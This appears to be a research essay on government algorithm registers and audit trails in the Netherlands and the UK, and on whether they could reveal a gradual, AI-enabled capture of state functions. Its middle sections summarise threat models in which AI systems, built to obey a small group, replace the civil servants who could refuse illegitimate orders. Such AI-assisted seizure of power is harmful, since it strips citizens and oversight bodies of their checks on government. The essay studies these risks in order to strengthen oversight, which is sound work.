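# Public Registers and Audit Trails of Government Algorithms as a Check on Gradual AI-Enabled Capture

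## Registers, audit trails and gradual capture

An algorithm register is a published list of the algorithmic systems that a public body uses, with an entry describing each one. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened early municipal registers in 2020, a Dutch national register followed, and the practice has since spread well beyond Europe. In *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena (2024) counted 75 active lists worldwide that gave at least each system's name, its purpose and the public body behind it. Universities and civil society groups run some of these lists. The US federal government's register, which it calls an inventory, had 3,611 entries on 13 April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump promised to drain the swamp. AI is making it unfireable* (2026).

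Some laws, including the EU AI Act, also require certain systems to log events while they run. Each log is a time-stamped note of one event, and the stored sequence forms an audit trail from which someone can later reconstruct what a system did and who acted on it. Governments introduced registers and logging duties mainly to inform citizens and manage risk. These records could also reveal a small group slowly taking control of state functions, but that depends first on what each of them contains.

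### Records about a system and records from it

*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) divides record-keeping into two kinds. The "capture" in its title refers to the way record-keeping reshapes the work it records, not to state capture. Records about a system cover how an organisation commissioned, built, deployed and monitored it, and include risk assessments, model specifications and staff manuals. Records from a system cover how it actually functioned: who used it, what they did through its interface and what result came out. Registers hold records about systems, and audit trails consist of records from them.

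An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A city's welfare department uses a tool, Income Check, to screen applications for income support. The software compares the income an applicant has declared with the tax file, then recommends that a caseworker either approve the claim or refer it for investigation. The department's entry in the city register might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
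|---|---|
| Name | Income Check |
| Owner | Department of Welfare |
| Purpose | Helps caseworkers assess applications for income support |
| Status | In use since January 2025 |
| Data | Declared income, household size, tax file |
| Impact classification (the department's own label for how serious the effects are) | High |
| Human role | A caseworker takes the final decision in every case |
| Assessments | Data protection: yes. Fundamental rights: yes |
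| Complaints | Through the city's complaints office |

For *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined a real register entry with eight municipal staff, ombudsman staff and civil society experts. The entry concerned Avola, a tool that caseworkers in a Dutch municipality use to assess eligibility for welfare. Avola is a rule engine, so it applies written rules and does not learn patterns from data. The entry covered the datasets, the relevant articles of law, the caseworker's discretion and the routes for complaints. About the risk assessments, however, readers learned only that the municipality had carried them out. The civil society participants could not tell when, or whether the results still applied to the version of Avola then in use. When the researchers obtained the fundamental rights assessment itself, they found that the municipality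 had not quantified Avola's errors, saying they were too marginal to count.

While it runs, Income Check would write lines such as this one:

```
2026-03-12T09:41:07Z  system=income-check/4.2  rules=2026-03-01
case=48213  declared=1640  taxfile=1910  output=REFER  reason=R17
user=cw-0386  action=ACCEPT  open_seconds=38  note=none
```

On the morning of 12 March 2026, version 4.2 of the software, using the rules that took effect on 1 March, found a gap between the declared income and the tax file and recommended an investigation. Caseworker 0386 had the case open for 38 seconds, then accepted the recommendation without typing a reason.

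The fields follow *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021), which advises organisations to record inputs, outputs, time stamps, software versions, unusual events and what the human users do. The paper insists on records of what actually occurs, because daily practice tends to drift away from written procedure. This could happen with Income Check. According to its entry, a caseworker takes every final decision. One acceptance after 38 seconds does not show otherwise, since the case may have been simple, but ten thousand such lines, with hardly a recommendation overturned, would suggest that the software was in practice making the decisions, although the entry remained literally true. A civil society participant in the Avola study raised a similar doubt about the real tool, that caseworkers might be short of time or reluctant to write the justification required to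 depart from Avola's recommendation.

Logs also have gaps. Readers can't interpret the code R17 without a document that explains the rule, and the log includes a caseworker's reasons only if the caseworker types them in. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what a record of a decision must preserve, rests partly on the premise that a record's content and organisation matter, not only its existence. If the designers of Income Check had left out the `rules` field, nobody could later establish whether two applicants had faced the same test.

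More logging is not always better. Cobbe and colleagues warn that indiscriminate recording gives reviewers too much material to work through and creates files that could interest law enforcement agencies or surveillance programmes. The second risk is arguably more serious for a study of capture, because if a trail identifies every caseworker who overrules the tool, their superiors have a list of them too.

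Privacy also limits who can read the audit trail. A department can publish its register entry for Income Check, but not the logs, because they contain claimants' incomes. In practice, outsiders will see the logs only if they have the power to demand them.

### Accountability as a relation

Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, supplied the model of accountability that both Cobbe and colleagues and Chappidi and colleagues use. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), he defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, an official or an agency, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a superior, a journalist, a parliament, a court or an audit office, and the consequences include fines, vetoes, a minister's resignation and bad publicity.

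Scholars disagree about whether the possibility of sanctions belongs in the definition of accountability. Bovens includes it because it separates being held to account from merely providing information. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Many audit offices and ombudsmen can expose mismanagement but cannot order a remedy, so they rely on parliament to put pressure on the minister.

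By this definition, a register alone does not amount to accountability. When the welfare department publishes its entry for Income Check, it informs the public, but no one in particular has asked a question that the department must answer. Bovens regards this kind of transparency as an important prerequisite because it can give a forum material to examine, but it does not guarantee that any forum will look. Accountability begins when, for instance, the city's audit office demands the logs for March, asks why caseworkers accept nearly every referral, and reports to a council that can withdraw the tool's budget. An oversight body is an institution that can examine the records and act on them in this way, such as an audit office, a regulator, a court or a parliamentary committee.

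Bovens, drawing on the work of Melvin Dubnick, traces the word "accountability" to the reign of William I of England, who in 1085 required property holders to give a count of what they possessed. Royal agents listed the holdings in the Domesday Books for the ruler's use, and the landowners swore fealty to the crown. In modern usage, the authorities answer to the citizens instead. A register of government algorithms provides this modern kind of accountability as long as some forum outside the government's control can use it, and a group that is taking over a state has a strong incentive to weaken such forums.

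### Sudden seizure and slow erosion

Gradual capture means that a small group gains control of state functions in many small steps, none of which looks like a seizure of power. A military coup, by contrast, is abrupt, illegal and easy to date. In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes how senior officers in such a coup send battalions to occupy important buildings, announce their victory over the radio and persuade the rest of the army that everyone else has already accepted it.

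In an "executive coup", a head of state who came to office lawfully fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law piece by piece to move power into the executive, so there is no single date on which power is seized. Davidson's fullest example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century but which many observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. Hungary is a more recent case of checks disappearing one at a time. Gradual capture resembles an executive coup, although the group taking power need not include a head of state. A few officials in one ministry, or a contractor whose software many agencies use, could in principle capture a function of the state without affecting the presidency.

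Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from the premise that either kind of coup needs helpers. It argues that even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, and that this dependence spreads power through society. Civil servants use discretion in carrying out orders, and they can refuse or expose an order they consider illegitimate. A leader who needs their cooperation must therefore offer reasons that a broad coalition will accept. Once AI systems can do the same work and are built to obey one person or a small group, the leader no longer needs that cooperation, and civil servants can no longer check the leader by withholding it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry most about the military, where drones and robots that replace soldiers could obey a single person. Among civilian institutions, they are particularly concerned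 about bodies that exist to restrain the executive, such as electoral commissions.

They add that governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. Cheap AI labour would let a leader do so, for instance to enforce laws selectively against political opponents or to widen surveillance. Their report also deals with AI systems that have hidden loyalties and with exclusive access to very powerful AI. The replacement of officials is the danger most relevant to registers, because it can happen through systems that public bodies buy and deploy openly.

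Others have made the same argument by looking at public administration. *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans* (Schneier on Security, 2025) argues that a president's orders often have no real effect until public servants change their behaviour, and that the number and continuity of those servants stabilise government. Executives who replaced them with AI could immediately change how government acts. LawAI's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law*, a research agenda by legal scholars, likewise contrasts human employees with AI agents that "may be perfectly obedient to their principal".

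How widely the argument applies is open to dispute. In April 2025, Davidson and co-authors tied their scenarios to AI far more capable than the systems of the time, able to surpass top human experts in fields such as strategy and public administration. Gradual capture requires much less capable systems. Income Check could be a simple rule engine and still apply whatever rules its owners loaded, every time. Davidson and co-authors also accept that AI systems will not slavishly obey leaders by default, since there will be pressure to make government AI follow the law. They doubt that this pressure will hold against leaders with real authority, in legal disputes where the right instruction is unclear, or in an emergency.

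Resistance by officials is not always a safeguard. In a lecture published by LawAI, a law professor and former US Justice Department attorney attributes civil servants' autonomy less to formal authority than to the practical impossibility of governing millions of employees. An elected government that automates a slow and obstinate office may only be carrying out the programme it won on. Automation therefore counts as capture only if the people and procedures that could have stopped misuse of the system can no longer do so.

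### Five signs of gradual capture

Five changes, taken together, would point toward gradual capture. The table shows what each might look like at Income Check and how an official could defend it.

| Sign | At Income Check | Ordinary justification |
|---|---|---|
| Officials who could refuse give way to software | The department stops replacing caseworkers who leave, and the tool closes routine claims itself | Lower costs, shorter waits |
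| Control over a system's instructions narrows to a few people | Two advisers to the mayor can change the rules without legal review | Quicker updates when the law changes |
| Systems gain new data and purposes | The tool takes in bank and travel records, and the police start to use its output | Better detection of fraud |
| Human review and appeals fall away | Caseworkers accept recommendations within seconds, and the time limit for appeals shrinks from six weeks to one | A backlog of cases |
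| Decisions fall unequally on opponents | Investigations cluster among members of a union that opposes the mayor | A real difference in how people fill in the form |

Every justification in the right-hand column could be true, so a single change at a single agency is weak evidence of capture. The case for capture depends on several of these changes, made across several systems over some years, all benefiting the same people. To notice such a pattern, an oversight body needs dated records that it can compare, not just an accurate description of Income Check as it stands today.

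Governments did not design most registers to detect a slow shift of control inside the government. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena list eight reasons why algorithmic transparency matters to a democracy, including access to information, due process, more efficient spending, learning between agencies and market information for technology companies. The list also includes citizen oversight, such as checking whether systems comply with the law and how public bodies allocate money, but it does not include detecting this kind of shift.

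The Dutch national register comes closer than most to being designed as a check on government. Its stated aims, as quoted by de Troya and colleagues, include "Increasing the controllability of the government", and its intended readers include the media and supervisors as well as citizens. Two German registers are at the opposite extreme. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) found that neither has public transparency as its core mission or detailed fields for risk and impact, and that one presents itself as a "marketplace for AI opportunities".

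An instrument can still serve a purpose its designers did not intend, much as investigators find fraud in accounts that a company keeps to run its business. Cobbe and colleagues think that even thorough audit trails will not provide information about the questions of power that automation raises. That may be too pessimistic. The `rules` field in Income Check's log would at least show when the tool's instructions changed, and adding a field for the name of whoever approved each change would show how many people still had a say in them.

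## Amsterdam, Helsinki and the Dutch national register

Amsterdam and Helsinki opened their registers on the same day in September 2020, at the Next Generation Internet Summit. Saidot, a Finnish AI transparency firm, built both. In their joint press release, *Helsinki and Amsterdam first cities in the world*, the two cities called the registers a window on the AI systems they used and invited residents to give feedback. Pasi Rautio, who managed Helsinki's AI projects, said the city was being open because it could use AI widely only if people continued to trust it.

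### What the cities published

Haataja, van de Fliert and Rautio (2020) explained the registers' design in *Public AI Registers*, written on behalf of Saidot, Amsterdam and Helsinki. They wanted a register to preserve the decisions and assumptions behind each system, from its development until the city retired it. Their template had eight main sections.

| Section of the entry | What the city should explain |
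|---|---|
| Overview | The system's goal and uses, the people it affects, and how it works in outline |
| Accountability | The responsible department, a contact person and any outside suppliers |
| Datasets | The data that trained the system and the data it processes in use |
| Data processing | The model's architecture and how the city measures its performance |
| Non-discrimination | How the city tests for unfair bias |
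| Human oversight | How staff can intervene, and what skills and training they need |
| Risks | Known risks, the measures against them, and the assessment methods used |
| Explainability | The reasons for individual outcomes, where automated decisions have serious effects |

The accountability section bears most directly on gradual capture. Haataja and colleagues asked cities to state when the person ultimately accountable for a system is not the person responsible for its technical development. A series of dated entries could show control of a tool passing from a department to a contractor. In the white paper, they also recommended references to supplier contracts and audit reports, but they expected that cities would have to renegotiate some contracts before suppliers accepted that much openness.

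Amsterdam and Helsinki had more than thirty AI projects under way between them in September 2020, but Cath and Jansen (2021), in *Dutch Comfort*, found only eight entries in the first versions of their registers. Helsinki's five mostly described chatbots for municipal services. Amsterdam's three covered automated parking control, a tool that picks out keywords in complaints about public space and forwards each complaint to the right department, and a model that estimates the probability that someone is illegally letting a home to holidaymakers. The cities included only systems that had at least reached a pilot, so the gap does not by itself suggest concealment.

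Amsterdam removed two entries from its register during 2021, one of them for a system that used gait recognition to monitor whether people kept 1.5 metres apart in the pandemic. That entry's page stayed online but no longer appeared on the register's homepage, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why.

### From a city project to a national register

The Dutch House of Representatives called for a national register after the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax office relied on automated systems and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. The register opened in 2022 under the Ministry of the Interior. In *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on the Dutch government website Digital Government, the ministry's head of AI policy, Suzie Kewal, describes Amsterdam as an obvious partner. The city had run its own register and, in 2020, had developed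 a procedure for checking an algorithm's legality, privacy and bias before deployment.

Amsterdam merged its register into the national one on 1 January 2025, partly to save on management costs, so a separate count of entries on the city's old site is now of little use. Readers can now compare Amsterdam's systems with those of Utrecht or the police in one place and under the same headings. But a city's disclosures now depend on a platform under a national ministry, which would matter if the group accumulating power were in the national government.

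The register has grown quickly since the merger. In a letter to parliament, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2025) reported 1,000 algorithms in September 2025, up from 675 on 1 January. By April 2026 more than 500 organisations had published over 1,300, and the ministry was aiming for 1,600 that year.

### How a system gets into the register

Before publishing an entry in the register, a Dutch public body has to make an inventory of all its algorithms, decide which belong in the register and in which category, and write and check the descriptions (Ministry of Housing and Spatial Planning, 2025, letter to parliament). Suppose the city using Income Check, the invented welfare tool from the previous section, is a Dutch municipality.

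The city must first notice that it has the tool, which is easy if its own programmers wrote the software but harder if Income Check came as one function of a larger package. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports on a study of ten national bodies by the Auditdienst Rijk, the central government's audit service. Five of the ten had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and two of them called this a blind spot. Officials were sometimes unsure whether an algorithm's developer or its user should register it.

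The next step is to sort the algorithms into three categories. Category A is for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act. Category B is for "impactful" algorithms, which the Ministry of Defence defines as those that have direct legal consequences for the people concerned or influence how the government classifies a person or group. Category C is for algorithms that an organisation has some other reason to publish.

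Income Check's category depends on a technical detail. The AI Act treats AI that assesses access to benefits as high-risk, but Income Check is a simple rule engine that does not learn from data. It would ordinarily fall outside the Act's definition of AI, so the city would place it in category B. If the supplier replaced the rules with a model trained on past fraud cases, the tool would move to category A, even if the caseworker's screen looked the same. In *Algorithm registration in the Netherlands must improve* (2025), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, defends the national register's wider scope on these grounds, pointing to simple decision algorithms that contain no AI but help to award or reclaim benefits.

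After sorting, the city writes, checks and publishes its description. The Ministry of General Affairs, the prime minister's department, has completed the whole sequence. In 2024 it finished an inventory of the algorithms it used, analysed the impact of each, found one impactful algorithm and published its description.

Larger organisations have more algorithms to classify. According to the Ministry of Finance, the Tax Administration had no algorithms in category A and 84 in category B. By mid-2025 it had dealt with 39 of these, which produced 35 entries because some were grouped together. The Ministry of Economic Affairs counted two algorithms in category A, ten in B and nine in C. The Ministry of Defence knew of no high-risk systems and was still looking for impactful ones. If it found any, it would first examine whether it could publish them.

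In all these cases, the body that uses the algorithm makes the inventory, chooses the category and writes the text. Outsiders see only the result. Officials could keep a system out of public view without falsifying an entry, by leaving it out of the inventory, classifying it as unimportant or deciding that publication was impossible.

### A benefits tool in the register

One real entry in the Algorithm Register concerns a tool much like Income Check. Its listing gives these details:

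| Field | Listing |
|---|---|
| Description | Helps municipal staff assess benefit applications, record the results and create the documents |
| Users | About 80 municipalities |
| Publication category | Impactful algorithms |
| Impact assessment | Field not filled in |
| Status | In use |
| Last change | 17 December 2025, 20:03 |

A journalist could learn from this listing that dozens of municipalities depend on the same software for decisions about people's income. This is useful for studying capture because whoever controls the software could influence decisions in all of them at once. The listing also includes a date, so anyone with an earlier copy would know to look for changes.

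The empty impact assessment field is more troubling, because the organisation that published the entry had itself put the tool in the impactful category. Someone may have assessed the tool's effects, but the entry doesn't show it. By contrast, the Environment and Transport Inspectorate's entry for a model that helps inspectors choose which inland vessels to check lists both a data protection assessment and an AI impact assessment.

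Gaps of this kind are common. The Auditdienst Rijk examined 37 entries from ten national bodies, and Gemeente.nu summarises the results. The organisations almost always completed the administrative fields correctly, but most of the substantive fields departed from the register's publication standard. The field for impact assessments was empty in two thirds of the entries. Under "considerations", where an organisation should weigh an algorithm's advantages and disadvantages, officials wrote almost only about advantages. Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries at all.

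The number of entries is also a poor measure of the number of systems. One listing covers a tool used in some 80 municipalities, while two listings with identical descriptions concern Signals, an open-source system through which residents report things to fix or clean up in streets and parks. The Tax Administration groups its algorithms, so one entry can cover several. A rising total therefore shows that organisations are publishing more, but not necessarily that the public can see a larger share of the systems the government uses.

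### What the register leaves out

Measuring that share requires a second list, compiled independently of the register. The Netherlands Court of Audit produced the best-known one for *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (October 2024). It asked 70 national organisations which AI systems they were using or had experimented with over the previous five years. All 70 replied, reporting 433 systems in total. Only 22 of these, or 5%, were in the Algorithm Register.

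Not every system had to be registered, so the 95% missing from the register were not all breaches of a rule. National policy gave organisations until the end of 2025 to publish their impactful AI systems, and many of the 433 systems did routine work such as transcribing interviews or searching internal documents. Only 120 were in actual use, while 167 were experiments still in progress, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status. Even if all 22 registered systems were among those 120, the register would have covered 18% of the AI in use.

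In other respects the 5% figure may be too high. The Court of Audit excluded military and national security systems, tools that civil servants used on their own accounts, and simple rule-based software, so it would not have counted a tool like Income Check. It also relied on what organisations chose to report and did not verify that their lists were correct or complete, so a system that an agency had hidden would have been absent from both the register and the audit.

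#### The incentive to classify low

In the same study, the Court of Audit concluded that organisations have an incentive to give their systems a low risk rating, because a minimal rating brings no further duties under the AI Act, whereas a high one brings strict requirements for risk management, data quality and transparency. Organisations rated 155 of the 287 systems in use or under test as minimal risk, 60 as limited risk and 30 as high risk, and did not know how to rate the other 42.

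The study does not show that anyone deliberately did so. Three organisations had systems that compare fingerprints, and rated them minimal, limited and high risk respectively. The Court of Audit points out that the Act classifies uses, not technologies, so all three ratings could be right. Some organisations described their ratings as provisional. One had labelled relatively simple AI "minimal" and advanced image and text processing "limited", and expected to revise several labels once it did the classification properly.

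An official's motive for choosing a label hardly matters to the risk of capture. One who wants to avoid paperwork would choose the same label as one who wants to avoid scrutiny, and the published entry would look the same. Someone outside the organisation therefore has to be able to examine how the algorithm is used and overrule the label.

#### Bodies that publish nothing

In July 2025 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had not registered a single algorithm. The same was true of over three quarters of independent administrative bodies, which carry out public tasks at some distance from a minister. Organisations that had published entries had carried out a fundamental rights assessment in only 5% of cases.

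Most municipalities publish nothing, probably for mundane reasons. The authority observes that smaller organisations often lack the staff to keep new technology under control, and the housing ministry warned parliament that people with the necessary IT knowledge were scarce. But when so few municipalities publish, one with something to hide can also publish nothing without attracting attention.

The authority returned to the subject in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026). While preparing for the AI Act, ministries had identified 370 algorithms, but in July 2025 they and their agencies had only 199 in the register. By late November the number had risen to 232. The register therefore covered at most 63% of the 370, and the share could be lower because some of the 232 may be simple algorithms, which the register accepts even though the Act does not apply to them.

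The kinds of algorithms that organisations register matter as much as the number. Nearly 20% of the algorithms registered or amended between June and December 2025 were for secure email or for removing personal details from documents, while 15% concerned the core municipal tasks of social services and care. The authority welcomes entries for office software but does not want them to distract from systems that affect decisions about citizens. It also warns that the algorithms of certain large partnerships, which operate widely but with little visibility, remain hard to trace. This gap is arguably the most serious for capture, because a function that several bodies share can easily escape the oversight of each.

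A register is also limited by what an organisation knows about its own algorithms. The Tax Administration uses more than a hundred algorithmic selection models, some of which pick out tax returns for closer inspection. A 2025 investigation by the data protection authority found that staff had justified many of the selection criteria by general experience or had not recorded their reasons. For some models, the organisation did not know whether a human intervened at all, so even if it had published an entry for every model, it could not have filled in the field for human oversight truthfully.

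### The missing legal duty

No Dutch law requires public bodies to use the national register. The government announced plans for a legal duty in 2022, but so far registration has depended on agreements and pressure from parliament. Ministries undertook to register all their high-risk AI by the end of 2025. After a motion by MP Six Dijkstra, each ministry also had to send a plan for its impactful algorithms, and the deadlines varied. The Ministry of Finance set 2025 for the Tax Administration and Customs but 2026 for the Benefits Office. Economic Affairs aimed for March 2026, and the housing ministry, which had one published algorithm in July 2025, set the end of 2026.

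Parliament also asked the government to consider whether the time had come for a legal duty. In September 2025 the state secretary for the interior, E. van Marum, replied that it was too early. Van Marum preferred to develop the Algorithm Framework, which is guidance for public bodies, into a standard that auditors could apply. An organisation would then answer for its audit report to an elected body such as the municipal council, whose scrutiny would support the work of central regulators.

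This argument is reasonable, since a duty to register would achieve little if officials filled in the fields carelessly, and an independent auditor could in principle check what a bare list leaves open. But the plan assumes that organisations know and use the framework. In October 2026 Gemeente.nu reported that six of the eight organisations in a second study by the Auditdienst Rijk had been largely unfamiliar with it beforehand. Staff who built and managed algorithms found it too complex, and only three of the eight organisations could largely show evidence that their algorithm complied with data protection law.

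The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens had already called in February 2026 for the rapid introduction of a legal duty to register algorithms, arguing that it would considerably improve both the number and the quality of entries. The increase in number seems more certain than the improvement in quality. Registration is currently voluntary, but under a legal duty a municipality that left out its fraud model would be breaking the law, and a court or regulator could act on that without first proving that the model had harmed anyone.

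### Do registers make harmful systems seem normal?

Less than a month after the two city registers launched in 2020, the philosopher Luciano Floridi published an editorial letter praising them. He thought that exaggerated fears were keeping society from benefiting from AI, and that cities could treat it as an ordinary public utility for managing an increasingly complex urban environment. He expected registers to help by showing people what AI did in everyday life and by creating a culture in which residents watched AI services and so determined how those services behaved. Floridi conceded that transparency can build only limited trust, but held that "the fact that someone may be watching is sufficient" to improve decisions about what a city should do with AI.

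Cath and Jansen, who had both done fieldwork on digital government in the Netherlands, wrote *Dutch Comfort* as a reply. Part of their objection was that the registers were voluntary and left out welfare and law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most harm. The registers also covered only the municipality's own systems, so Amsterdam listed its crowd-monitoring experiment but not the facial recognition trials the police were running in the same places. Cath and Jansen doubted that the most sensitive systems would ever be added.

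Cath and Jansen also argue that when a city registers a system it has already decided to use, public debate shifts from whether the city should use it to how well the city has documented it. They call this "ethics theater", by analogy with airport security measures that reassure people without making them safer. They doubt that public scrutiny restrains anyone much, because it falls to a few overworked researchers, journalists and campaigners.

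Later events have contradicted their prediction about sensitive systems. The national register now includes the police facial recognition system CATCH and the police system CAS, which forecasts where crime is likely. It also includes a model from the Child Care and Protection Board that predicts whether young sex offenders will reoffend, and a Utrecht algorithm that analyses the backgrounds of young people suspected of drug crime or at risk of being drawn into it. The complaint that registers appear too late is also weaker now, because the national register marks some systems as "in development". However, publication followed years of parliamentary motions, so it does not show that voluntary openness would have been enough.

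The Dutch evidence on whether anyone watches these registers is mixed. Parliament noticed how thin the national register was and forced every ministry to produce a plan, which it could hardly have done without a public list to check for gaps. Lisette Kalshoven, who leads Amsterdam's work on digital rights, says that openness also pushes an organisation to stay critical of its own algorithms. But this pressure works mainly on officials who already intend to publish, and has little effect on those who leave a system out.

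The worry about normalisation is harder to test, and the best evidence for it may be the "considerations" field. If officials list an algorithm's benefits and almost none of its drawbacks, their entries read like advertisements, and someone who reads hundreds of them could well come to see each new system as routine. That would help a gradual capture go unnoticed. But withholding the entries would deprive journalists and auditors of dated descriptions to compare, without making the capture any easier to notice.

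Cath and Jansen call the cities' registers a laudable first step and want them to be part of a political framework that sets clear boundaries on the use of AI. Their position seems stronger against capture than Floridi's, which relies on the good faith of the body that publishes the register. An oversight body would need to question that good faith if it suspected that a small group had taken control of the publisher.

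## The UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard

The UK government had already made publication compulsory for its own departments, by policy rather than by law, while the Dutch government was still considering a legal duty to register algorithms. The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template that a public body fills in for each tool. Completed records go into a public repository on GOV.UK. The Government Digital Service, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), runs the standard and the repository.

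### From pilot to requirement

The Cabinet Office launched the standard on 29 November 2021. *Standard for Algorithmic Transparency* (2021), a ministerial statement in Hansard, described the UK as one of the first countries to make progress on a national standard of this kind. The Cabinet Office's launch post, *What is our new Algorithmic Transparency Standard* (2021), prioritised tools that deal directly with the public, such as chatbots, and certain tools that influence decisions.

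Few bodies volunteered, and the total stood at six when a member of the House of Lords questioned the minister Lucy Neville-Rolfe (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*. The member also asked how many tools had no report. In an answer from the same month, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, the Cabinet Office conceded that the government had "no comprehensive view" of the automated tools that public authorities were using.

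Sources disagree about when publication became compulsory, but the best-supported date is 6 February 2024, when ministers announced the requirement in their response to a consultation on AI regulation. The government's own *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) gives that date, and later ministerial answers also give February 2024. *Designing transparency for government AI*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives 2025.

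The requirement had little practical content at first. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 answer to parliament, the minister Saqib Bhatti said the first phase covered the 16 largest ministerial departments and HMRC, the tax authority. These began to map their tools in March 2024, but the government did not publish the rules on which bodies and tools were in scope until 17 December. Until then, outsiders could not tell with confidence whether a missing record broke any rule.

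### Which bodies and tools are in scope

The requirement applies to ministerial and non-ministerial departments. It also applies to arm's-length bodies (public bodies that work at some distance from ministers) that provide frontline services or routinely deal with the public, such as HM Land Registry and the prison and probation service. The government recommends the standard to the rest of the public sector, including local councils, but does not require it.

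Police forces are free to ignore the policy because they are operationally independent of the government. DSIT's *Response*, an answer to a freedom of information request, lists only two police records, one from Hampshire and Thames Valley and one from West Midlands. The policy also excludes every organisation that the Freedom of Information Act does not cover, including MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The Ministry of Defence, by contrast, was in the first phase.

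Within these bodies, a tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect people, or if it interacts directly with the public. A tool that only sorts or scores cases for a human can meet the first test. The duty begins when the tool enters a pilot.

The same software can be in or out of scope depending on who uses it and for what. A program that turns handwriting into text is out of scope when it digitises an archive, but in scope when it reads application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting and harm their chances. Income Check, the invented welfare tool, would need a record if a central department ran it but not if a city did. Although the policy refers to "complex algorithms", the tool's simplicity would probably not exempt it, because the guidance treats a tool's use as more relevant than its complexity.

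Some of the excluded tools matter for gradual capture. The policy exempts algorithms that check whether entries in several databases refer to the same person, when the purpose is to clean up a database. But linking data can give a system new powers over people, and the clean-up may happen years before anyone uses the result for a decision. Software that drafts internal documents or answers civil servants' questions is also exempt, so a ministry could replace much of its advisory staff with AI without having to publish anything, as long as the software wasn't used for decisions about individuals.

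### How a department writes and clears a record

Each department in the scheme names a single point of contact, who looks for algorithmic tools across the organisation and coordinates the records. A lead for each tool then gathers information from the staff who use it, the data scientists and any supplier. The official guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), estimates that writing the record takes three to five hours once the lead has this information.

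Clearance may take longer, since the draft can go to the department's data ethics, legal and communications teams and its senior leaders. The guidance warns that a record may attract media scrutiny and advises the lead to have senior leaders and the communications team approve it before publication. The central ATRS team offers feedback and uploads the final text.

Nobody in this chain is independent of the government. The central team can question a vague answer, a check that many Dutch organisations don't face, but it relies on the department to tell it that the tool exists.

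### What a reader learns from each tier

The template has two tiers. Tier 1 is a short summary for the general public, while Tier 2 is a detailed account for journalists, civil society groups and other public bodies. The guidance illustrates both tiers with a fictional council that uses an algorithm to allocate secondary school places.

| | What the reader learns | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
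| Tier 1 | The tool applies published admissions criteria to every application. The council introduced it to save work and reduce errors that had come to light in appeals. | Whether errors have in fact fallen |
| Tier 2, on ownership | The organisation, the team, the job title of the senior official accountable for the tool, and any supplier's role | The names of the people who can change the criteria, and who approved the last change |

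The rest of Tier 2 is more technical. Ian Murray's ministerial answer *Public Sector* (2025) lists the decision-making process, human oversight, technical specifications and risk assessments among the details that departments must publish. Since version 4 of the template, released in May 2025, the data section has separated the data developers used to build a model from the data the model processes in operation.

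According to the fictional description, the algorithm will let schools use more criteria in future, such as travel time on foot or by public transport. A parent who read this would know in advance that the tool's rules may widen. To find out when they did, and which children lost a place as a result, the parent would need the council's internal files and logs, because the standard, like any register, describes tools rather than individual cases.

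Real records have the same limit. One, from the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency, describes a tool that rates garages by the risk that they are breaking the rules on MOT tests, the UK's roadworthiness checks, so that inspectors know which to visit first. A garage owner who suspected that inspectors were singling out a minister's critics could learn from the record that these ratings exist, but the evidence would be in the scores and the list of visits.

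The record identifies the official only by job title, which also limits what a reader can infer. If a minister replaced an independent-minded official with a loyalist in the same post, the record would still be accurate and would not need updating.

#### When a record changes

A department that retires a tool must submit an updated record with the phase changed to "Retired", and the change then appears in the published record. This is valuable because the retired tool stays visible, whereas one of Amsterdam's disappeared from its register's homepage in 2021. But the policy does not require the earlier wording to stay public.

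The standard's guidance shows how hard it can be to follow such changes. It is dated 5 January 2023 but discusses an announcement from February 2024. GOV.UK's note on a May 2025 revision records only that the guidance was updated. An outside website that compares versions of *Guidance for organisations using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), the page that introduces the document, shows one of the edits, a harmless change from "algorithmic transparency reports" to "ATRS records". Keeping dated copies of a record would help people detect more serious edits to it.

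### Exemptions and national security

The exemptions follow the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which lets anyone ask a public body for information it holds. Under the scope and exemptions policy, officials imagine that someone has requested a complete internal version of the record. If they would release it in full, they publish it in full. If they would withhold some details, they remove those details or describe them more generally. If they would refuse even to confirm or deny that the tool exists, they publish no record.

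According to the policy, complete secrecy should be rare. When national security or another exemption covers a whole field, the policy recommends that the department mark the field as exempt and give a general reason. It includes two examples. One reads "EXEMPT: National security". The other explains that details of the datasets could help hostile actors evade the tool and so endanger the country's defence, and it cites the relevant section of the Act. Departments may use the first, even though only the second gives critics a specific claim they can dispute.

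An overly general answer is harder to detect than a marked exemption because officials need not label it as incomplete. They can name a broad type of data instead of the actual sources, or summarise how a tool works instead of describing its architecture. A reader may then be unable to tell whether officials were vague deliberately or out of laziness.

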